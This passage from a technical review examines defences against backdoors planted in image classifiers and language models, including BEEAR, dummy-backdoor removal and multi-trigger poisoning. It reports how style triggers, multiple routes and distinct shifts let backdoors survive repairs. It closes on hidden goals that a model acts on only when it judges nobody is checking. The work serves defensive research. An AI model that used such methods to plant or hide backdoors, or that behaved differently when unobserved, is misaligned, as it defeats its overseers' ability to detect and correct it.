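(w_k − w_j) · (xᵢ + s) ≥ 0 for every other class j and every image i

Ten classes and 2,500 images give 22,500 conditions. For each competing class, only the image that is hardest to move matters, so nine conditions are enough, and a standard solver finds the answer.

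Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues reasoned that a backdoor makes its target class unusually easy to reach, so that class's vector should be much shorter than the others. They converted the lengths into standard scores, which count how many standard deviations each length lies from the average over all classes. They tested six types of backdoor on three image sets:

| Image set | Classes | Shortest vector, clean network | Vector for the attacker's class, backdoored networks | Next shortest, backdoored networks |
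|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | −1.48 | −2.35 to −2.92 | −0.14 to −0.55 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 43 | −1.52 | −2.66 to −4.65 | −1.25 to −1.52 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | −2.45 | −4.18 to −6.85 | −1.94 to −2.61 |

The attacker's class stood out in every case. A score of −2.92 is close to −3, the lowest possible score among ten classes, which would require the other nine vectors to have the same length. The method needs its own threshold for each image set, since the −2.0 used for the first two would have raised a false alarm on the clean Tiny ImageNet network. It also assumes that the attacker has targeted only one class.

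This idea would be harder to apply to language models, because they have no fixed list of classes to compare. A defender could measure how long a vector must be to elicit each of several behaviours, but a safety-trained model already has a refusal direction, so a fairly short vector may produce harmful answers even in a model with no backdoor. The defender would have to compare the model with a clean copy of itself, which they usually lack.

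Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues report that the shortest vector for the attacker's class is strongly similar to the real trigger shift. They plot the two against each other neuron by neuron, and show that the neurons with the largest values largely overlap, but they print no cosine similarity. The solution of their problem has the form

s = λ₁(w_k − w₁) + λ₂(w_k − w₂) + …

with one term for each competing class and no λ below zero. So s consists only of directions that raise the attacker's class above the others. With ten classes and 512 numbers in the hidden state, it is confined to nine dimensions. Its resemblance to the trigger shift means that by the last hidden layer, the trigger shift too has become mostly a push towards the attacker's class. That says little about how the trigger got there, for the same reason that the last layers of a language model say little about where triggers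 converge.

Their removal experiments included a control that BEEAR lacks. They first trained each network to classify images correctly even after adding the vector for the attacker's class. Then they repeated the training with the vector of a randomly chosen class at each step, and separately tried switching off the fifth of the neurons that the attacker's vector singles out. The figures are average attack success rates over the six backdoors:

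| Image set | No defence | Training with the attacker's class | Training with random classes | Switching off neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.7% | 2.4% | 4.7% | 46.0% |
| GTSRB | 99.0% | 2.4% | 4.2% | 35.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 99.8% | 0.4% | 3.9% | 16.8% |

Random classes worked almost as well as the attacker's class. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues attribute this to the random choice occasionally landing on the attacker's class, but on Tiny ImageNet this happens only about once in 200 steps. Training against any vector that pushes images towards a wrong class may be enough to weaken most backdoors. Using the attacker's class still reduced accuracy less on two of the three image sets, and it removed two backdoors that otherwise kept working 17% and 20% of the time. If language models behave similarly, BEEAR could succeed even when its δ is quite unlike the trigger shift.

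### Other inputs that still work after a repair

A perturbation can produce the attacker's answer without using the backdoor. Abad and colleagues point out that a classifier may label a picture of a cat as a dog because the change to the image activated a backdoor, or because it made the image look more like a dog to the network. In a language model, δ might likewise activate the backdoor or just make a harmful request look harmless.

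Abad and colleagues easily found other slight changes to images that do not resemble the planted trigger but shift the hidden state in the same direction and lead to the same class. They then applied two existing repair methods to their CIFAR-10 networks. The original trigger's success rate fell to between 7% and 21%, near the 10% expected from guessing, but the alternative triggers still succeeded on 74% to 87% of images after one repair and 63% to 85% after the other. (In their introduction, they give a figure above 90%.) Retraining a network against one of the alternative triggers did not remove the backdoor either.

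These results suggest that testing the original trigger, as Zeng and colleagues did, is not a reliable way to judge a repair. However, Abad and colleagues tailored each change to one image and one network, and clean classifiers are also vulnerable to tailored changes. Their main results for clean networks cover only the planted trigger, which had no effect. Some of the remaining 63% to 87% may therefore come from the ordinary fragility of image classifiers rather than the backdoor. Abad and colleagues suggest that a single change effective on many images would be much stronger evidence.

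Their measurements also seem to conflict with the idea that a backdoor brings the attacker's class closer to every image. When they changed images only enough to cause any mistake at all, the attacker's class was among the least common results, so they conclude that it is not near most images. The two findings can both hold because the two teams measured different distances. For a single image, the nearest wrong class may be one that the image happens to resemble. A vector that must move every image into the attacker's class has to be long enough for the hardest image. A backdoor may greatly reduce that length without changing which class is nearest to a typical image.

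### One path or all of them

Suppose a model gives harmful answers whenever either of two routes is open, and each route needs two signals:

harmful answer = (a₁ and a₂) or (b₁ and b₂)

The planted trigger supplies a₁ and a₂. A search for δ rewards only the model's answer, so it may return a vector that supplies b₁ and b₂ instead, particularly if that vector is shorter. Training the model to refuse under this δ could close the route through b₁ and b₂ but leave the trigger working. Any one open route is enough for δ to elicit the behaviour, so a complete repair has to close them all. If a repair had a 90% chance of closing each of four independent routes, it would close all four only about 66% of the time.

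Within a single route, by contrast, removing a₁ alone stops the trigger, but adding a₁ alone does nothing. This may be what happened in Gaperon, where removing the German features stopped the German trigger but adding them produced no German. Adding a direction to see if it elicits a behaviour is therefore not a reliable test of whether the trigger uses that direction.

Real models probably have several routes, as the experiments on refusal directions suggest. Ward and colleagues also found that the model sometimes backtracked when their direction was absent and sometimes did not backtrack when it was present.

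Repeating the search after each repair, as BEEAR does, helps when there are multiple routes. Once training has closed the easiest one, the next search has to find another, and this can continue until no short route is left. The length of δ would show this progress. If each round needed a longer vector to get "Sure", the short routes would be closing one after another. If the length stayed the same while the direction changed, many equally good routes would remain. A defender running BEEAR with fixed settings could record both length and direction with almost no extra computation.

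### Controls that would settle the question

A researcher who plants a backdoor knows the trigger and has the model from before the backdoor went in. That is enough for five comparisons, each of which addresses a different way in which δ could mislead:

| Control | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| Cosine similarity between δ and the average trigger shift, at the same layer and token | δ points somewhere the trigger never goes |
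| Length of δ divided by the length of the trigger shift | δ works only because it is very long |
| The same δ in the model before the backdoor was planted | δ exploits something that every copy of the model has, such as its refusal direction |
| Random vectors of the same length | Any large disturbance has the same effect |
| How much δ directly raises the score of "Sure" | δ forces one word without using the later layers |

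The first two tests work best together. In the three-number model, the average trigger shift is (2, 0.5, 0.5), which is about 2.1 units long. The vector (20, 5, 5) has a cosine similarity of 1 with the shift but is ten times as long. The vector (0, 2.5, 0) is only 1.2 times as long as the shift, but their cosine similarity is 0.24, so the vector's component in the shift's direction is 28% as long as the shift. Neither vector would pass both tests, though both raise the score for insecure code at least as much as the trigger does.

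A cosine is also hard to interpret without a baseline. A value of 0.2 would be far above chance, but an ordinary jailbreak's shift might give 0.2 too. The dummy-backdoor study made this comparison for two triggers, and the same could be done for δ.

Ward and colleagues ran versions of the last three controls on their backtracking vector, although their model had no backdoor. They compared an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model with the base model it was fine-tuned from. They computed a vector from each model's hidden states at layer 10, in the text shortly before the reasoning model backtracks. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, and either one made the reasoning model backtrack more often, but neither had this effect in the base model. The direction already existed before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning seems to have changed what the later layers do with it.

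The same result for a backdoor would be good evidence that δ depends on something the attacker's training added. The opposite result would be harder to interpret, because if triggers for harmful answers work by turning off refusal, a δ that follows their path exactly would also work in the clean model, perhaps at a greater length. Measuring the length δ needs in each model is therefore more useful than testing only whether it works in the clean one.

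Ward and colleagues also added random noise, the average hidden state, a magnified copy of the hidden state itself, and vectors from other kinds of reasoning step. The backtracking vector had a much larger effect than any of these, but noise also noticeably increased how often the model wrote "Wait". A fair test of δ should therefore compare its effect with those of many random vectors.

The check on the wanted word matters particularly for BEEAR, because its search rewards only "Sure". If part of δ lies along the output-weight direction for "Sure", that part can stay in the residual stream to the end and raise the word's score directly, without affecting how the model judges the request. Ward and colleagues tested for this by multiplying their vector by the output weights for "wait" and "but". The layer-10 vector did not favour these words. Vectors from later layers did, but they were worse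 at making the model backtrack. Zeng and colleagues could run the same test on δ in seconds. They could also read the model's full answers under δ, since a model that opens with "Sure" may go on to refuse. They report its answers to the real trigger before and after the repair, but not its answers under δ.

Passing all five tests would still not prove that the trigger depends on δ's direction. Testing that requires removing the direction and checking whether the real trigger stops working, as Kim and colleagues did with directions computed from known triggers. The same test on a direction found by a search without the trigger would test BEEAR's central claim more directly than any of its published results. If the trigger still worked after the removal, δ would be producing the same answer by a different mechanism.

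## When would triggers not share a shift?

If triggers share a shift because they lead to the same behaviour, they should share less as their behaviours diverge. Other conditions could also prevent the sharing, or stop a defender's search from finding it:

1. The triggers cause different behaviours.
2. The defender's examples of bad behaviour do not match what the backdoor does.
3. The trigger runs through the whole prompt, as a writing style does, instead of occupying a few tokens.
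4. An attacker plants several triggers that work side by side.
5. An attacker who controls the training presses the hidden states of triggered prompts to resemble those of ordinary prompts, which would leave little shift to find.

### Eight behaviours in one model

In June 2026, the Inria group that had traced Gaperon's triggers published *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, a study of how backdoors for different behaviours affect one another. The researchers used two sizes each of Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Gaperon, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They continued each model's pre-training on web text to plant eight backdoors, except that the Gaperon models already had the two language switches:

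| Kind of behaviour | First backdoor | Second backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Language | continue in French | continue in German |
| Sentiment | describe something positive | describe something negative |
| Fixed sentence | write "MY NAME IS BOB" | write "MY NAME IS ALICE" |
| Letter case | write in capitals | write in lower case |

Each trigger is a string of three rare words, such as "Toska Meraki Tartle" for Bob, and comes 25 to 50 words into a passage.

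To remove one backdoor, the researchers trained the model for 20 more steps on web text. About 200 of the passages (1%) contained that backdoor's trigger but continued as normal, so the model learned to ignore it. They then tested all eight triggers on 1,000 new passages. A control run with no triggers in the text left the backdoors working, so further training alone does not explain the results.

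Removing one backdoor often disabled others. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either letter-case backdoor also suppressed the French one, but removing the Bob backdoor barely affected it. Most of these effects held in both directions.

This gives some, though uneven, support to claim (c), that triggers for different behaviours shift prompts alike. French and German are closely related. Letter case has less in common with language, but both change how a text is written rather than what it is about. But in Iwahana and colleagues' cross-task test, removing a trigger for insults left much of a backdoor for harmful answers in place.

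The effect also held between backdoors from different training stages. In the larger Gaperon model, removing either of the language switches from pre-training removed the other and weakened the lower-case backdoor, which the researchers had added later. Removing the lower-case backdoor weakened both switches.

Removing one trigger can also disable another even if the two don't share a direction. In Gaperon, the attention head with the strongest overlap between the two language switches writes nearly perpendicular vectors for French and German. Training the model to ignore one trigger may change such a head and so disable both.

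In every model, the fixed-sentence backdoors, Bob and Alice, behaved differently from the others. Removing other kinds of backdoor barely affected them, and their success rates stayed near 100%, but removing Bob or Alice weakened some of the others. Bob and Alice also did not affect each other equally, although their sentences differ by one word. The researchers suggest that a fixed-sentence backdoor relies on a broader or more robust mechanism than one that produces a general behaviour.

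A simpler explanation is that the model has learned these sentences with very high confidence. Weakening the trigger's signal by, say, a third might change the next word from French back to English but not be enough to replace "MY". Bob could then share much of its shift with the other triggers and still work. The success rates alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

### Comparing what each removal changed

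To explain why only some removals carried over, the researchers compared the changes that each one made inside the model. For every attention head and MLP, they recorded the output at the last token of prompts containing trigger b, before and after a removal. They then averaged the cosine distance between the two outputs, which is 1 minus their cosine similarity:

d = average of [ 1 − cos(output before, output after) ]

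Each removal therefore has a profile, with one number per component. The cross activation shift distance (CASD) between removing some other backdoor b′ and removing b itself is the sum of the gaps between the two profiles:

CASD = Σ over components | d(removing b′) − d(removing b) |

Suppose a model has three components, and removing the French backdoor changes them by (0.6, 0.3, 0). If removing the German backdoor changes them by (0.5, 0.2, 0.1) on the same prompts, the distance between the two sets of changes is 0.3. If removing the Bob backdoor instead changes them by (0.1, 0, 0), the distance is 0.8. Before any removal training for the second backdoor, its changes are all zero and the distance is 0.9.

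In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the removals that suppressed French ended at a distance below 300, while those that failed stayed higher. Attack success remained near 100% until the distance fell past a critical point, then dropped sharply. The rank correlation between the distance and the remaining attack success averaged 0.929 in this model (a value of 1 means the two always rise and fall together).

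This correlation is weaker evidence for shared shifts than it seems. Its data points are successive steps of the same training runs, and any two quantities that change steadily during training will correlate. The fall in success may also cause the fall in distance. Once a model stops answering a trigger in French, the components that determine the next word will have changed much as they do when the French backdoor is removed directly.

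The measure also records how much each component changed, but not in which direction. A component whose output is (1, 0, 0) could move to (0.4, 0.92, 0) in one removal and to (0.4, 0, 0.92) in another. Both count as a change of 0.6, but the cosine similarity between the two changes is only 0.3. The distance between two removals could therefore be zero even if they push the model in quite different directions.

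The summary figures overstate the correlation in the smaller models. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the paper gives 0.875 as a mean, but this is the correlation with all eight backdoors pooled. The eight separate correlations average 0.66, and the one for a backdoor that the model had barely learned is close to zero.

### A lesson about strange words

The researchers' main caveat is that all eight triggers are strings of three rare words. Training a model to ignore one may teach it to ignore such strings in general, and the other backdoors would then fail even if their triggers didn't share a shift.

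This can't be the whole explanation, because the triggers for Bob and Alice have the same form and survived. To test a different form, the researchers also replaced the trigger for positive sentiment with ten owl emojis, kept the French trigger, and removed each backdoor in turn. Removing the French backdoor had little effect on the owl backdoor, but removing the owl backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. This suggests that some of the effect does not depend on the trigger's form, but the test is not very informative because the researchers had chosen a pair that affected each other only weakly to begin with.

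The effect was also stronger when the researchers used a higher learning rate or a larger proportion of passages containing the trigger in the removal training. Gentler removal of the same backdoor from the same model would have suggested less sharing. The results therefore show which backdoors can be removed together, but they don't give a fixed measure of how much those backdoors have in common.

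### One direction tried on several behaviours

*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* tests claim (c) more directly by applying the average trigger shift of one backdoor to others. The shift is the difference between average hidden states on triggered and clean prompts. The researchers subtracted it from the hidden states of triggered prompts in other backdoored models to see whether this stopped the behaviour, and added it on clean prompts to see whether this caused the behaviour.

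| What the backdoor makes the model do | Reduction in attack success when subtracted | Behaviour on clean prompts when added |
|---|---|---|
| Answer harmful requests | 79.8% | 89.9% |
| Refuse harmless requests | 77.0% | 26.0% |
| Write "WE ARE WATCHING YOU" | 62.0% | 99.0% |
| Give unsafe advice for one country | 39.4% | 67.7% |
| Mislabel a review (fine-tuning) | 0.0% | 61.0% |
| Mislabel a review (edited weights) | 1.9% | 20.0% |

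The direction carried over well to some behaviours and hardly at all to others. The first two rows are the most surprising, because the two behaviours are opposites. If the direction were just the refusal direction, subtracting it should help against one backdoor and make the other worse. It may instead represent something more general, such as the model having switched out of its normal behaviour. Or the steering may have been strong enough to disrupt any unusual response. Steering with a random direction of the same length would have tested this.

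The researchers obtained better control with individual features from sparse autoencoders. Five features were among the ten that changed most in at least two of three backdoors, but the same feature could have quite different effects on different backdoors. Suppressing one of the five stopped the refusal backdoor completely and had no effect on the fine-tuned review backdoor. Amplifying another produced mislabelled reviews on 89% of clean prompts, but suppressing it did not stop the mislabelling. The researchers conclude that the shared structure is not universal.

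### When the defender describes the wrong behaviour

A defender who searches for a vector has to describe the behaviour it should produce. Zeng and colleagues say that BEEAR may be of limited use when this description is far from what the attacker wants, for example when the backdoor inserts web addresses.

BEEAR's training perturbs the model's hidden states only on harmful requests. A backdoor that adds a web address when someone asks for a good bank fires on ordinary requests, where the model isn't trained to behave well under perturbation. BEEAR could do even worse against a backdoor that makes a model refuse harmless requests, because the defender would be training the model to refuse.

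The experiments of Kim and colleagues show that knowing the trigger doesn't solve this problem. One of the defences they compared inserts the known trigger into everyday instructions, pairs each with a normal answer and trains the model on the result. It cut the success rate of backdoors for insults and refusals to 1% or less, but a backdoor that inserts a secret key into code still worked 84.0% to 91.5% of the time, depending on the model and trigger. The model had probably learned to ignore the trigger in conversation but not when writing code. A description of bad behaviour therefore has to cover the situations in which the backdoor fires as well as its answers.

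The search can find the wrong direction even when the description is correct, because it needs to find only one path to the behaviour and the trigger may use another. The French trigger does so in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*.

Iwahana and colleagues point out that a backdoor can trigger an essentially unlimited range of behaviours, whereas an image classifier has a fixed set of labels. They suggest planting and removing several dummy backdoors for different behaviours, which would take more computation and might make the model less useful. The eight-backdoor study suggests how to choose them. One dummy for a language switch might also cover letter case, but a backdoor that writes a fixed sentence would probably need its own dummy.

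### Triggers that run through the whole prompt

BEEAR's worst published result is against a backdoor triggered by a writing style. Iwahana and colleagues tested BEEAR on three Llama 3.1 8B models, each with a different backdoor for harmful answers. The table compares BEEAR with ordinary training on refusals and with their own dummy-backdoor method. The MT-Bench column shows helpfulness before and after BEEAR.

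| Trigger | No defence | Refusals only | BEEAR | Dummy backdoor | MT-Bench, BEEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.8% | 57.6% | 8.1% | 1.0% | 5.30 → 1.59 |
| Shakespearean style | 92.9% | 87.9% | 58.6% | 7.1% | 5.21 → 4.74 |
| Question pattern | 77.8% | 24.2% | 16.2% | 2.0% | 5.04 → 4.56 |

BEEAR cut the string trigger's success rate to 8.1%, but only by badly damaging the model, which then scored 1.59 on a ten-point scale. That score would be consistent with a model that refuses almost everything, although Iwahana and colleagues do not describe its answers. The style trigger still worked on 58 of 99 requests.

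The Shakespearean trigger that BEEAR cut to 0% in its original experiments was a fixed passage, so it was a long string. Here the trigger is spread over every token of a rewritten request, and triggered prompts need not share any wording. BEEAR's δ changes only the last five tokens, so later layers can still detect the style from the other tokens.

The result could mean that either BEEAR's method or the hypothesis behind it failed. Several facts suggest it was the method. Iwahana and colleagues ran each defence once, using default settings that they didn't tune for these models. A defender who watched the MT-Bench score, as BEEAR requires, would have noticed it collapsing.

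In the same paper, string and style triggers had similar average shifts, and removing a dummy string backdoor also disabled most of the style backdoor. These results are the strongest reason to blame BEEAR's search. If a shared shift exists in these models, the search probably didn't find it. Kim and colleagues' success with known triggers also suggests that a usable direction can exist where a search would struggle to find it, although they did not try a style trigger.

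Other evidence counts against the hypothesis. The style trigger was the hardest of the three to remove for every method that had much effect, including ordinary refusal training. Compared with that training, BEEAR removed a further 49.5 percentage points from the string trigger but only 29.3 from the style trigger, as we would expect if δ resembled the string's shift more closely. The dummy method may also have succeeded by strengthening refusal in general rather than through a shared shift.

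Some of the 58.6% may be unrelated to the backdoor. Rewriting requests in the style of the Bible usually prevented refusals even without a backdoor for that style. Shakespearean rewriting might have a similar effect, which a repair aimed at the backdoor would not remove.

The missing measurement is the cosine similarity between the δ that BEEAR found in the style model and the style trigger's average shift. A low value would mean that the search had found another way to produce "Sure", and the hypothesis could still be true. If the value was high and the trigger still worked after training, resisting a vector in the shared direction would not be enough to disable the trigger, and the hypothesis would be of little use to a defender even if it was true.

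Other comparisons suggest giving little weight to results from a single model. *BackFlush* (2026), which compares eight defences on three kinds of model, reports that BEEAR failed to identify several triggers. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests attacks and defences under uniform conditions and finds that a defence's effectiveness depends on the model's architecture and how much safety training the model has had. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, a defence called CROW, which trains neighbouring layers to have similar hidden states, left average attack success at 5.0% in a Gemma model and 63.3% in a Qwen model.

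### Several triggers side by side

Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, planted three triggers together, "James Bond", "Martin King" and "Paris France", in models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. Each trigger made the model mislabel text in classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. They compared these models with ones that contained only one of the triggers.

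The triggers did not interfere with each other. In the Llama model, "James Bond" worked 89.5% of the time alone and 88.2% alongside the others, and no trigger's success rate changed by more than two percentage points in any model. With "Tom Jerry", a name the researchers had not planted, the models gave the wrong label about 20% of the time, their ordinary error rate.

Sivapiromrat and colleagues conclude that the triggers "occupy distinct and non-conflicting regions" of the model's hidden states. If that were true of the states that produce the behaviour, one perturbation could not reproduce the effect of all three. But they inferred the separate regions from success rates and did not measure hidden states in this experiment. The success rates would look the same if all three triggers produced an identical shift, because triggers with the same goal would not interfere by sharing one. Iwahana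 and colleagues' models are a counterexample to the inference, since they contained pairs of triggers that both worked well and had nearly parallel shifts.

A second experiment in the same paper points towards sharing. The researchers planted "James Bond" together with two other triggers, whose token vectors were either close to those of "James Bond" (such as "Jim Bar") or further away. They then tested incomplete and broken-up versions of the trigger in the Llama model:

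| Text in the prompt | Planted alone | Planted with two close triggers | Planted with two distant triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "James Bond" | 86.8% | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| "James" | 42.7% | 70.9% | 43.0% |
| "James" and "Bond", 20 tokens apart | 43.7% | 86.4% | 45.7% |

Similar triggers made the backdoor respond to a much wider range of text, while dissimilar ones made no difference. Sivapiromrat and colleagues infer that the model learns one shared representation for similar triggers. This inference fits the evidence better than the first, but it is about how the model recognises a trigger, not the shift that produces the wrong label.

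The two findings are compatible if recognition and behaviour are separate steps. The model could have a separate detector for each unrelated name and a shared detector for similar names, with all the detectors feeding the same later computation. Sivapiromrat and colleagues' repair experiments fit an early recognition step, although they don't isolate it. Resetting the poisoned model's MLP weights in layers 0 to 20 to their original values and retraining them on clean data cut average attack success from 90.3% to 34.5%. Doing the same in layers 7 to 27 cut it only to 49.3%.

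Lin and colleagues saw diverse paths in the middle layers, but these may be an example of the first condition rather than an effect of coexistence, because their triggers began with different target behaviours. The evidence does not show that planting several triggers for one behaviour keeps their shifts distinct. An attacker might make the shifts distinct on purpose. Zeng and colleagues and Iwahana and colleagues both mention backdoors with unusual shifts as a possible way around their defences, but neither team tested one.

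### Hidden goals that nobody planted

Researchers plant backdoors partly to study the danger that a model will acquire a hidden goal during ordinary training and act on it only in some circumstances. The shared-shift hypothesis is hard even to state for such a model, because nobody chose a trigger whose shift a researcher could measure. If the model behaves badly only when it infers from many details of the prompt that nobody is checking, no single edit would remove the cue.

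Such a model would probably meet the first three conditions. Its behaviour would vary with the opportunity, its developers could not describe that behaviour in advance, and its cue would be diffuse. Of the triggers planted in the experiments above, a writing style is the closest to such a cue, and it was the trigger BEEAR handled worst.

The Gaperon results are mildly encouraging because removals carried over between backdoors from pre-training and backdoors from later training, so a shared mechanism doesn't require both to have been planted in the same way. However, the relationship with CASD was looser there, with a correlation of 0.721, and the language switches stopped working at a greater distance from their reference than the later backdoors did. More importantly, the developers had still trained the pre-training backdoors by pairing a fixed string with a fixed behaviour, and hidden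 goals would lack that pairing.

The study that tried one direction on several backdoors also came closest to testing a general kind of bad behaviour. It used a probe like Anthropic's, built from 50 yes/no questions that separate aligned from misaligned answers without mentioning any trigger. Adding the probe's direction caused the backdoor behaviour on 41% to 100% of clean prompts, though the 100% results for mislabelled reviews may mean only that a strong push makes the model give the same label every time. Subtracting the direction reduced attack success by 44.0% at best, and by less than 5% for the refusal backdoor and both review backdoors. A general direction therefore works quite well for causing bad behaviour, but the triggers mostly did not depend on it.

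The probe was also poor at detecting triggers. Across six models, its AUROC ranged from 0.40 to 0.74, where guessing gives 0.5. Anthropic's probes exceeded 0.99 on its sleeper agents, but the comparison is not quite fair because Anthropic built a new probe for each model, while these researchers reused the probe from one backdoor unchanged on the others. Still, a defender looking for an unknown goal would need a probe that works across backdoors, and this one did so only weakly, even among backdoors that researchers had planted.

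Tests on planted backdoors are therefore better at showing that a defence is weak than at showing that it would catch a hidden goal. A method that fails when the defender has correctly named the behaviour, as BEEAR did with the Shakespearean style, is unlikely to succeed when nobody can name it. Success against a string such as "SUDO" is much weaker evidence of how a method would perform against a hidden goal. A more realistic stand-in for such a goal would be a backdoor triggered by a judgement about the situation, such as whether a conversation looks like a test, with a harmful action that varies between prompts.
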